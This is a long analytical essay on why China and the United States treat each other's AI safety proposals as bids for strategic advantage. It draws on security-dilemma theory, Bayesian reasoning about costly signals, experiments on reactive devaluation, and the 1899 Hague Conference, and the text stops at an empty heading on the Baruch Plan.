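# How China and the United States read each other's AI safety proposals as bids for strategic advantage

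## The security dilemma and three suspicions about a safety proposal

China and the United States have each called for rules, tests or institutions to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each has tended to read the other's calls as bids for strategic advantage. In unofficial talks between experts from the two countries in the spring of 2026, for example, American participants suggested cooperating on testing and safety evaluation, since a catastrophe that began in one country would soon reach the other. Some Chinese experts feared that joint tests would be used to gather intelligence on China's leading AI companies, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an account by someone who took part in such talks.

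The American suggestion was a safety proposal, meaning a call by a government, or by a body that others take to speak for its side, for rules, limits, tests or institutions to reduce the dangers of AI. Most such proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It is hard to tell from the proposal alone whether the Chinese experts were right, because a country that wanted only safety could have used the same words as one that wanted to gather intelligence. International relations theorists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in relation to weapons.

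### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The political scientist John Herz coined the term around 1950, and the British historian Herbert Butterfield described nearly the same predicament at about the same time. According to Booth and Wheeler's *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* (2008), Herz started from groups that have no higher authority to protect them, so each relies on its own strength, which frightens the rest. Butterfield started from the psychology of leaders, who know that their own intentions are peaceful and fail to grasp how anyone else could fear them. According to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), Butterfield saw no way for leaders and diplomats to overcome their mutual suspicion.

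In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used two games to examine when the security dilemma is severe and when it is mild. In the stag hunt, hunters who work together catch a stag and all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter's first choice is to cooperate, and the main reason to defect is doubt that the others will cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by exploiting a partner who cooperates, so players have a reason to defect even without that doubt. In both games, a state is more likely to cooperate if it can survive a partner's cheating and if it expects the partner to keep its word.

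Jervis added that the dilemma nearly disappears when observers can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, provided that defence is at least as strong as attack. A peaceful state can then arm itself without alarming its neighbours. This distinction is hard to draw for AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them and help an attacker break in. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. If he is right, careful drafting will do little to change how a rival receives a safety proposal, whereas on Jervis's view it could do a good deal.

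Booth and Wheeler divide the security dilemma into two decisions. A government must first interpret what the other side is doing and then choose a response. Misplaced suspicion can create hostility that neither side wanted, while misplaced trust leaves the government open to coercion.

### Why rules can alarm as weapons do

Even a rule that limits every state fixes how strong each may become relative to the others, and a rival may object to that more than to any single ship or missile. At the London naval conference of 1930, the United States refused to let Japan build heavy cruisers up to 70 percent of the American level and held out for 60. Japan's spokesman replied that the ten-point difference made an American attack possible, and that insisting on it suggested the United States wanted to keep that possibility open. Jervis notes that American naval officers agreed that a ratio of ten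 to six would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. Japan's reading of the consequences was therefore sound, whether or not it was right about American motives.

Defensive measures run into the same problem. The George W. Bush administration presented its planned missile defences as protection against Iran and North Korea. Booth and Wheeler recount that Russian and Chinese planners saw that the defences could also support an American first strike by blunting the retaliation. Similarly, a testing regime that makes frontier AI less likely to cause an accident also makes it safer for the leading country to use.

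A proposer that knows its purpose is peaceful often assumes that the other side knows this too, and so treats an objection as proof of bad intent. Jervis illustrates this error with Secretary of State Dean Acheson's remarks in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Acheson said that any nation that felt the treaty was aimed at it should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. A government that believes in its own AI safety proposal can easily make the same mistake and take a refusal as evidence that its rival means to race ahead carelessly.

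The parallel with weapons is limited because a state can refuse to sign a treaty but must face a foreign fleet. A proposed rule becomes threatening when refusing it would hurt the state, for example through lost markets, a reputation for recklessness, or a standard that foreign customers adopt anyway.

### Three suspicions and what each predicts

The hostile readings of AI safety proposals come down to three, which differ in what they lead one to expect.

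One suspicion is that a proposed rule would freeze the proposer's lead by holding both sides where they stand. If this is correct, one would expect the proposal to restrict new capabilities but not existing ones. One would also expect it to come from the leading side when its lead is shrinking, because a state that is pulling ahead has little reason to want a freeze. Some Chinese observers think the American record fits this pattern. Geopolitechs reports their view that Washington seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small, and turns to pressure and restrictions when the lead is overwhelming.

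The suspicion of slowing a competitor is that a rule would in practice bind or burden the other side more than the proposer. Signs of this would be duties that fall on whatever the rival depends on, exemptions or lax enforcement at home, a proposal that arrives when the rival is gaining speed, and a proposer that keeps up its own pace. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning that would produce such a rule. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. A state that believes it must get there first will prioritize not slowing itself and slowing everyone else. The paper rejects that view, but a government that suspects its rival of holding it will scrutinize any call for restraint. In October 2026, a month after an American call to slow frontier AI, the Chinese commentator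 She Zongming (佘, 2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, mocked the big American companies for urging a slowdown while they released one flagship model after another.

The suspicion about shaping standards is that the proposer wants to write the definitions, tests and membership rules that others must follow. If it is correct, the proposal should contain few hard limits and much about who belongs, who certifies and where the secretariat sits. It should also appear early, before other norms have settled, or soon after a rival publishes its own proposal. In July 2025 the Trump administration and the Chinese government issued AI plans within days of each other. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu reads both as attempts to base the world's rules on one country's political model, and says the timing was no coincidence. (She calls the Chinese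 plan, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, by the name of a 2023 initiative.) Her reading of the contents is plausible for both plans. The timing is weaker evidence, because China announced its plan in Shanghai in late July, the month when the city holds its big annual AI conference.

All these predictions share a weakness, because a sincere proposer may behave in the same way. The leading country has the most capable models, so it usually meets a new danger first, and it may do so just as its lead is narrowing. Geopolitechs attributes the American interest in talks in spring 2026 both to alarm at Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find software flaws and rapidly turn them into working attacks, and to a growing sense in Washington that Chinese models were only months behind. To tell such motives apart, a government needs other evidence, above all costly signals,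 which are acts that a state seeking only advantage would lose too much by imitating. It must also guard against reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary made it.

### How the design of a rule decides who gains

Suppose that one number measures a country's AI capability. The leader is at 100, the follower is at 80, and each gains 10 points a year. The gap is 20 points. The follower's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's present level. It equals the gap divided by the follower's yearly growth, which is 20 / 10, or two years. Four simple rules produce very different results.

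| Rule | Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Gap | Position of the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 10 | Stays at 20 | Two years behind |
| Freeze in place | 0 | 0 | Stays at 20 | Behind for good |
| Common ceiling of 110 | 10 for one year, then 0 | 10 for three years, then 0 | Closes | Level after three years |
| Both halve their growth | 5 | 5 | Stays at 20 | Four years behind |
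| Only the leader slows | 5 | 10 | Shrinks by 5 a year | Level after four years |

A freeze and a ceiling can sound alike in a speech because both require countries to stop. But a freeze holds each country at its current position, which makes the gap between them permanent, while a ceiling sets the same limit for both and lets the follower catch up. If the leader reaches the ceiling in one year and the follower in three, the leader waits two years for the follower to draw level.

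Halving both growth rates is the most instructive case because the rule treats both countries identically, yet each can still believe that it loses. Suppose a score of 130 brings a decisive military advantage. Without a rule, the leader reaches that score in three years and the follower in five, so the leader holds the advantage alone for two years. If both halve their growth, the leader needs six years and the follower ten. The dangerous period then lasts four years, and the follower has reason to see the rule as a disguised freeze.

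The leader, by contrast, worries that it will keep the bargain and the follower will not. If the leader slows to 5 points a year while the follower secretly continues at 10, the follower reaches 130 after five years and the leader after six. Even if nobody cheats, the leader may end up in the last row of the table by slowing down alone. Geopolitechs describes an American concern that requiring a review before the release of every model as capable as Mythos would slow American releases and let Chinese developers catch up. Washington would therefore want similar reviews in China. An American official would see that request as a way to avoid slowing down alone, but a Chinese official may see it as an attempt to slow a competitor, and it fits both descriptions.

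The arithmetic also depends on whether capability compounds, as it might once AI speeds up AI research. At 10 percent a year, the gap grows from 20 points to about 52 in ten years. At 5 percent, it grows only to about 33. A follower that cares about the capability gap might then welcome the slowdown, though its lag in time would still roughly double. If the follower progresses partly by learning from the leader's models, a leader that slows alone will slow the follower too, which weakens the leader's objection.

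These disagreements rest on the distinction between absolute and relative gains. An absolute gain is what a state gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement, while a relative gain is what it gets compared with its rival. A ceiling of 110 might give both countries an absolute gain by sparing them a catastrophe, yet still eliminate the leader's advantage. Jervis advises states to make cooperation more rewarding for the other side, but adds in a footnote that the benefits must not strengthen the other side so much that it becomes a greater menace later. This condition probably holds for most trade in AI services, but it may not hold for a technology that officials expect to decide military power. In that case, even a large shared benefit can fail to persuade. A proposer who dwells on how much it would gain makes matters worse because, as Jervis observes, the other side may infer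 that it is getting the smaller share.

### The size of the American lead in late 2026

Real governments do not know the gap as exactly as the example supposes. The widest recent gap in test scores comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one score. The AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that, in the version current in early December 2026, the American model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, in twelfth place. Six weeks earlier, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, had recorded the same Chinese model at 55, against 58 for the leader. Stronger American models appeared in between, but Artificial Analysis also changed the index, adding harder reasoning, real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private test questions. Qi thinks the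 new version is fairer because it shows differences that older tests missed.

Measured in time, the gap looks smaller than an 18-point difference suggests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take to match closed models' earlier scores. On December 3 he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own combined index, found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, so they approximate the national gap only because the best open model is Chinese. Raschka put the American open-weight model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. Direct comparisons of the two countries give somewhat longer lags. Geopolitechs cites an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards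 and Innovation that placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, and an Epoch AI estimate of roughly seven months for Chinese models on average. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months.

The lead looks smallest when expressed as a percentage. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found the top American model ahead by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. Such figures deserve caution because the percentage gap can shrink while the time lag stays the same. In the worked example with no rule, the follower rises from 80 to 90 percent of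 the leader's score in ten years but remains two years behind throughout.

A fair estimate of the US lead in late 2026 is three to nine months, and the newest scores suggest it is widening. If Washington seeks guardrails only when its lead is small, as the Chinese observers believe, it should have been more interested in them in May than in December.

The United States has more computing power than China, but the size of its lead is harder to establish. Qi writes that Chinese companies caught up despite clearly lacking computing resources on the American scale, and She names computing power and money as their handicaps. Industry observers cited by Hajdari say that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and concentrate on raw capability. A common cap on the computing power used to train a model would stop the better-equipped country first, as the ceiling does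 in the example. A halt to new data centres would preserve the present imbalance, as a freeze does. American export controls on chips already put China at a disadvantage, which makes it harder for Beijing to treat a proposal about computing power as purely a safety measure.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

Language is another source of misreading. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. A Chinese document about AI *anquan* may therefore concern models that escape human control, the protection of computer systems, or the removal of politically sensitive content, and only the context shows which. In July 2024, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. It listed this alongside food and drug safety, biosafety and disaster relief, and dealt with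 AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though he finds the exact risks unclear.

Other documents suggest the opposite. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) examines a set of Chinese standards, due to take effect in November 2025, that require developers to test chatbots with at least 2,000 questions and to refresh the questions monthly. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standards, treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. In December 2024, 17 companies had signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Western analysts welcomed as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. Ten of those companies contributed to these standards. The evidence supports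 both accounts, since a government can fear both runaway AI and political dissent and use the same word for protection against either.

For an American official, the overlap strengthens the suspicion that China is trying to shape standards, because a Chinese proposal for global AI safety might also include rules on political speech. Chinese readers can also misread American proposals, since "AI safety" translates into a Chinese phrase that can equally refer to national security. Geopolitechs found that the two sides used the term for different things in the unofficial talks of 2026. The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and loss of control over future systems, while the Chinese concerns ranged from content rules and model registration to American chip restrictions.

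## How a government infers a rival's motive

Even if China and the United States agreed on exactly what AI safety covers, each would still have to work out why the other had made a proposal about it. A sincere rival would rather keep an agreement than exploit a partner who keeps it, while a rival seeking advantage would rather exploit that partner. Neither government can observe which kind it faces, so it can only judge how likely each kind would be to do what its rival has just done.

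Governments seldom fit either type neatly. Their motives can be mixed, as American ones seem to have been in the spring of 2026, and officials in the same government can want different things from the same text. The distinction is still useful because the receiving government mainly needs to know how the other side will behave after signing.

### Revising a belief after a proposal

Suppose a government sees a 30 percent chance that its rival is sincere, and the rival then proposes joint safety tests. The government thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a sincere rival would make such a proposal. It puts the chance at 60 percent for a rival seeking advantage, since talking about safety makes a good impression whatever the motive.

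Out of 100 such rivals, 30 would be sincere and 70 would be seeking advantage. Of these, 24 sincere rivals and 42 advantage-seekers would make the proposal, so sincere rivals would account for 24 of the 66 proposals. The government should therefore raise its belief that the rival is sincere from 30 percent to about 36 percent. The increase is small because either kind of rival would probably have made the proposal. This way of revising a belief in light of evidence is called Bayes' rule.

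Suppose the rival first opens its own companies' unreleased models to foreign testers and asks for nothing in return. A rival seeking advantage would be very reluctant to do this, so the government puts the probability of such a rival doing it at only 0.1. Or suppose the proposal arrives together with tighter limits on the chips the receiving government can buy. A sincere rival might still do that, but much less readily than one seeking advantage.

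| Proposal | Probability if the rival is sincere | Probability if it seeks advantage | Belief in sincerity, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.6 | About 36% |
| Costly | 0.8 | 0.1 | About 77% |
| Bundled with measures that hurt only the receiver | 0.3 | 0.9 | About 13% |

The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. A gesture so demanding that sincere rivals made it with a probability of 0.08 and advantage-seekers with a probability of 0.06 would raise the belief that the rival is sincere to 36 percent, the same as the ordinary proposal. A more demanding gesture is stronger evidence of sincerity only if the added demands deter a larger proportion of advantage-seekers than of sincere rivals.

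The probability that an advantage-seeker would make a given proposal is also the hardest number to judge, because the analyst has to imagine how a clever opponent would behave. An analyst who puts it at 0.4 instead of 0.1 for the costly proposal ends up 46 percent confident, rather than 77 percent, that the rival is not seeking advantage. Two officials can therefore start from the same view of a rival, reason correctly about the same offer and still disagree.

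If the rival makes no ordinary proposal, belief in its sincerity falls to about 18 percent, so even a rival seeking advantage has a reason to propose something. Seven ordinary proposals would raise that belief above 75 percent if each were independent evidence. Repeated proposals raise it less than that, because a rival that has made one for show will easily make six more.

### How sure a government needs to be

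Whether to accept a proposal depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely the rival is to be sincere. Suppose that trusting a sincere rival brings a gain of 1 and trusting an advantage-seeker brings a loss of 3. If *p* is the probability that the rival is sincere, accepting is worth *p* − 3(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.75. Only the costly proposal in the table exceeds this threshold, and it does so narrowly.

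If the harm from trusting a rival wrongly is *k* times the gain from trusting it rightly, a government should trust the rival only when the probability that it is sincere exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). When the harm is nine times the gain, that threshold is 90 percent. Officials who expect AI to decide military power may well assume a ratio that high, and they would then reject the proposal that requires sacrifice as well.

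The starting belief matters just as much. If a government began at 10 percent, its belief would rise only to 47 percent after the costly proposal, and it would refuse the proposal without making any error of logic. The refusal would look like stubbornness or bad faith from the outside.

A proposer can also lower the threshold. An exit clause or a small first step might cut the loss from misplaced trust to half the gain from well-placed trust. The threshold would then drop to one-third, and even the ordinary proposal, at 36 percent, would pass. This example quantifies Jervis's point about surviving a partner's cheating.

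### What makes a signal costly

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of making a signal costly. A government can sink costs, which it bears at the outset whatever happens later, or tie its hands, so that it bears a cost only if it breaks its word. Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender bears at the start but can later lower by its own conduct. In AI, paying for a team of foreign inspectors would sink a cost, a public promise not to deploy a particular weapon would tie a leader's hands, and yearly audits would impose instalments. A shared testing centre that recovers its cost only if both sides use it would involve a reducible cost. In Quek's experiments, every mechanism could raise credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when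 they were low.

Senders may expect too much of such signals. In three earlier experiments, Quek found that players with strong resolve were more likely to sink costs, but that the receiving players did not give way as the senders expected. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested how decision-makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, respond to these signals. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how these politicians judged a state's resolve. The weight they gave the signals varied widely with their general outlook on foreign policy, but little with their political or military experience. A costly AI proposal may therefore persuade one official but not another.

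Much of this research concerns threats, where the sender wants to prove that it will fight. Reassurance works differently, and the political scientist Andrew Kydd has modeled it formally. Kydd assumes that benign and hostile states lose equally when a partner exploits their cooperation, but that only a hostile state gives up a gain by not exploiting its partner. A benign state is therefore always somewhat more willing to risk cooperating, so there must be a level of stakes that benign states accept and hostile ones refuse. Kydd concludes that two benign states can reassure each other, however suspicious they are at first, if they begin with stakes of the right size.

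Offensive realists, who think that great powers can almost never be confident of one another's intentions, doubt that any stakes in practice would make cooperation a reliable sign of a state's motive. They argue that a hostile state will cooperate while the stakes are low and defect once it has more to gain, and that even a benign state will not dare to cooperate when the stakes are high. An emergency hotline for AI accidents is probably a low-stakes case, since a government that planned to race ahead would lose very little by installing one.

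### A laboratory test of reassurance

In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model on 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates, and collected 8,046 observations over 18 sessions. In each game, the researchers paired players at random and assigned each one a benign or hostile type. Players knew their own type but not their partner's. They knew only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds.

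Each pair played two rounds. In the second, two benign players who cooperated earned $1 each. A benign player who defected against a cooperator earned 67 cents, two defectors earned 33 cents each, and anyone who cooperated with a defector earned nothing. Hostile players had the top two payments reversed, so they earned the most by defecting against a cooperator. The first round used the same payments multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2, which set the stakes. Between rounds, players saw what their partner had done and guessed whether that partner was benign or hostile.

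With these payments, the size of the first step determines whether a hostile player gains by pretending to be benign. Suppose one partner in three is benign and players trust only a partner who cooperated in the first round. A hostile player who pretends to be benign gives up 33 cents times the stakes factor. The player earns an extra 67 cents in the second round, but only if the partner is benign, so the average gain is 22 cents. Pretending therefore pays only when the factor is below about 0.67.

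A benign player can expect the same 22 cents from being believed. If it cooperates in the first round, it gains 33 cents times the factor with a benign partner and loses the same amount with a hostile one, for an average loss of 11 cents times the factor. It should be willing to cooperate until the factor reaches 2, where the average loss equals the 22-cent gain. Cooperation should therefore reliably identify a benign player when the factor is between 0.67 and 2.

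The same calculation exposes a weakness in Kydd's optimism. When only one partner in ten is benign, the window still exists, as the model predicts, but it runs only from 0.20 to 0.25. A government would have to estimate the stakes very precisely to hit it, and in diplomacy no one tells it what the stakes are.

The students behaved partly as the model predicts. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, and observers' trust rose more when the stakes were higher. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating after middling stakes, but they did so only a little over 40 percent of the time. The highest rate in any condition was 54 percent, when two-thirds of players were benign. When one-third were benign, pairs with no real conflict of interest failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time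 at middling stakes.

This is a poor result, because trust was easier to justify in this game than in the earlier example. A benign player in the second round gained 33 cents by trusting rightly and lost 33 by trusting wrongly, so its threshold for trusting was 50 percent rather than 75. Yet benign players defected 43.4 percent of the time when cooperating in the first round would have been rational. These defectors guessed their partner's type correctly in 65 percent of cases, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated, and they raised their trust less after seeing a partner cooperate.

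Yoder and Haynes think the direction of these effects should hold for policymakers, who presumably reason at least as well as undergraduates. They are less sure about the size, since more rational players might come closer to the model. Officials have more experience and advice than students playing for a dollar, but they also face larger losses, unknown odds and opponents who lie, none of which should make them more trusting.

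In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between the two groups' decisions. This is a reason to take results from students seriously, though it doesn't show that any particular result holds for officials in Washington or Beijing.

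### Words and deeds

In *Can Rising Powers Reassure?*, Powers and Strange (2023) surveyed a group closer to policymaking, 813 staff of American foreign-policy think tanks and advocacy groups, along with 551 members of the public from an online panel that was not nationally representative. Respondents read about an unnamed, fast-growing, non-democratic country with a large programme of foreign aid and investment. The researchers varied whether the programme followed international good practice and whether the country's leaders sounded satisfied with their influence in world economic institutions.

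Conduct mattered much more than speeches. Among the policy staff, 29.5 percent saw the country as a threat to American security when it followed good practice, compared with 56.2 percent when it did not. Dissatisfied speeches raised the figure only from about 39 to 46 percent. Reassuring words lowered the perception of threat by a further 14.9 percentage points among both the staff and the public when the country's conduct was good, but had no detectable effect when it was bad.

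The researchers also asked whether the country should have more influence in the major economic institutions. Good conduct raised support among the policy staff by 24 points, but speeches expressing satisfaction had no significant effect. The speeches could therefore change what people believed without making them more willing to give the country influence. Powers and Strange suggest that respondents thought it unnecessary to give more influence to a satisfied country and unwise to give it to a dissatisfied one.

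These respondents are more like the experts who take part in track-two dialogue (unofficial talks between scholars, retired officials and company staff) than like serving officials. The study also covers only Americans. Aid has established norms of good conduct, while AI has few, so a Chinese government that wanted to reassure Washington through its behaviour would first have to know which behaviour Washington counts as good.

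### The fixed image of an enemy

Strong evidence may not change a government's mind about a rival, though the discussion so far assumes that it will. In a 1962 study, the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. Holsti found that when Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he attributed this to Soviet weakness or failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union barely changed.

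In May 1956, for instance, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles remarked that he would rather have the men doing guard duty than making atomic bombs. By that reasoning, the Soviet Union was threatening whether it enlarged its army or cut it.

A fixed image of this kind changes how likely an official thinks each type of rival is to make a concession. An official who thinks a weak advantage-seeker is as likely as a sincere state to make a given concession should keep their estimate at 30 percent, however large the concession. Each step in the reasoning can be sensible. Dulles had a point about the troops, since the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, did want to save money on soldiers and rely more on nuclear weapons. But if an official can find such an explanation for every possible concession, nothing the rival does can count in its favour. One safeguard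 is to write down, before the next offer arrives, what a sincere rival would do that an advantage-seeker would not.

Discussion among advisers may not change a fixed view of a rival. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment on how groups judge an adversary's resolve. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and revised them less in response to new information. The study concerned resolve rather than sincerity, but if the pattern holds for both, an AI safety proposal that required sacrifices from the rival would change a committee's view less than that of a member judging alone.

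### The same offer from a different author

The psychologists Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger and their colleagues ran the best-known experiments on reactive devaluation. In the 1980s, they asked pedestrians in the San Francisco Bay Area about a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. When the researchers attributed the plan to President Ronald Reagan, 90 percent thought it favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 percent when they attributed it to unnamed policy analysts and 44 percent when they attributed it to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

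Some of that drop may have been reasonable. A pedestrian who knew nothing about missiles had few clues besides the author's name, and could fairly assume that Gorbachev would not propose something bad for his own country. An expert who can check the terms has less excuse, because the number of warheads a treaty removes does not depend on who drafted it.

Another study by the same group is harder to explain in this way. The researchers showed two possible compromises to Stanford students who wanted the university to divest from companies active in South Africa under apartheid. The students tended to see whichever plan the university seemed about to adopt as the smaller concession. Both plans had the same author, so merely being on offer appears to have made a plan less attractive. A government that grants a rival's request may find that the rival now wants something else.

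*Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* reproduces a passage in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon describe a 2002 study by Ifat Maoz and colleagues. Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israelis less favourably when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to the Israeli government. Pro-Israeli Americans likewise saw a hypothetical plan as biased towards the Palestinians when they thought Palestinians had written it. The first result is more striking because the respondents marked down terms their own side had drafted. These Israelis had a stake in the outcome, so they resemble officials more than passers-by in California do, but they lacked a negotiator's access to legal advice and private contacts.

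Governments usually decide in groups, but groups may not correct their members' biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases linked to hawkish choices, including reactive devaluation. Groups were just as biased as individuals. Neither putting a leader in charge nor letting members decide as equals helped much, and more diverse groups were about as biased as the rest.

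In the worked example, reactive devaluation can make a government count its suspicion twice. A belief of 30 percent means odds of 3 to 7 that the rival is sincere, and those odds already reflect all of the government's reasons for suspicion. The costly proposal multiplies them by eight, to 24 to 7, or 77 percent. If officials then judge the text more harshly because of who sent it, they may apply the 3 to 7 a second time. That lowers the odds to 72 to 49, or about 60 percent, and a proposal that should have passed the 75 percent threshold fails. To avoid this, a government could have some of its specialists assess the terms without being told who wrote them, although nearly all experts would recognize an American or Chinese draft on AI.

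### Seeing it from the other side

Diplomats and scholars often recommend that each side imagine how it looks to the other. *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) tested this advice with parallel survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Both publics, especially the Chinese, showed the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation.

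In *Effort versus accuracy*, Landau-Wells (2024) reports that the effect of taking an adversary's perspective depended on what respondents already believed about that adversary. This may be because people imagine the other side acting on the motives they already attribute to it. Someone who thinks Beijing wants to dominate AI, for example, would try to take its perspective by imagining a government looking for ways to do so.

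Other evidence is slightly more hopeful. In *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes*, Don Casler and Dylan Groves surveyed 6,292 people in three waves about possible agreements with China or India on climate change or nuclear non-proliferation. Asking people to consider the other country's perspective modestly raised support for cooperation, but only among those with weak party loyalties. The two findings may be compatible, because agreements draw attention to shared interests and military moves draw attention to danger. A rival's safety proposal could draw attention to either.

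Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is the Security Dilemma?*, tested several other ways to reduce perceived threat among American and Chinese respondents in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, or how each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these prompts easily reduced the perceived threat. This is evidence against the hope that better explanations will calm the public. It is weaker evidence against Jervis's argument about telling defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a reminder in a survey does not make anyone able to tell them apart.

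Surveys of the public matter to officials mainly because a leader who accepts a rival's proposal must defend it at home. Officials also have intelligence reports and specialists, and can question their counterparts. But knowing more about a rival is of limited use to someone who cannot see why the rival is afraid, and Landau-Wells found that understanding another person's fear is difficult even without rivalry or deception. In a survey of 839 Americans, half were asked why they considered climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and the other half tried to guess the reasons of people who were concerned. Only the guessers who shared the concern did better than chance, though the others seemed to be trying. If the same holds between governments, an American official who fears losing control of AI should be able to understand a Chinese scientist with the same fear, but will find it much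 harder to see why Beijing feels threatened by an offer of joint tests.

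## Two earlier cases with open archives: the Hague Conference of 1899 and the Baruch Plan of 1946

Officials who receive a rival's proposal can only guess at what its leaders said in private, but historians can sometimes find out later. Papers, memoirs and telegrams that have since become public show much of what lay behind two offers to limit weapons. Russia was falling behind its rivals when it proposed the Hague Conference of 1899, and the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons when it presented the Baruch Plan in 1946.

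### The Tsar's call to halt armaments

In August 1898, Russia's foreign minister, Count Mikhail Muravyov, gave foreign diplomats in St Petersburg a message from Tsar Nicholas II inviting their governments to a conference on the excessive armaments that burdened every nation. Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, points out that the Russians wanted only to freeze armaments at existing levels and leave the balance of power as it was. Many people, however, expected a conference on disarmament.

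The Peace Palace Library (2017) recounts that Nicholas's call met with disbelief because he was building up his own forces, and that it gained momentum only after the United States replied positively. Germany reacted coldly. Delegates from 26 countries nevertheless met at The Hague in May 1899, where the Russians asked them not to enlarge their home armies or military budgets for five years.

According to the history website 239 Days, many delegates soon suspected that Russia had made the offer out of fear. Britain and Germany were arming quickly, while Russia was expanding in the Far East and could not keep up. Quick-firing field artillery was a particular difficulty because re-equipping a whole army with it was hugely expensive. The new guns had carriages that absorbed the recoil, so crews did not have to re-aim after each shot and could fire several times as fast.

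Russian ministers' own accounts confirm the delegates' suspicion about the artillery. Early in 1898 the war minister, Aleksei Kuropatkin, suggested to the Tsar that Russia and Austria-Hungary both agree not to buy such guns for ten years. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, recalled in his memoirs that he opposed a deal with Austria-Hungary alone because it would reveal Russia's lack of money. He claimed to have argued for a general limit on armaments instead. Witte liked to put himself at the centre of events, so his part is less certain than Kuropatkin's.

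The offer could still have been sincere. The account on 239 Days allows that the Tsar himself may have meant it. The Russian historian Leonid Istyagin, drawing on new archive material, stresses an unprecedented alliance between Russian diplomats and the international peace movement. Their campaign popularized the argument that a world war would be a disaster for everyone who took part. A government that is short of money can also believe this argument, and the shortage may make it more willing to accept it.

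Russia wanted an arms freeze in 1899 because it expected to fall further behind if the competition continued. A leader whose lead is shrinking can also want a freeze, so Chinese calls for restraint in AI can attract the same suspicion as American ones.

Russia's proposed freeze failed. A German delegate, Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, denied that armaments were crushing his country and argued that troop numbers alone were a poor measure of strength. The conference did agree to create a court for voluntary arbitration. Russia then adopted its own quick-firing guns, but this is only weak evidence against its sincerity, because a sincere government whose rivals had refused to stop would have bought them too.

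### The Baruch Plan, step by step

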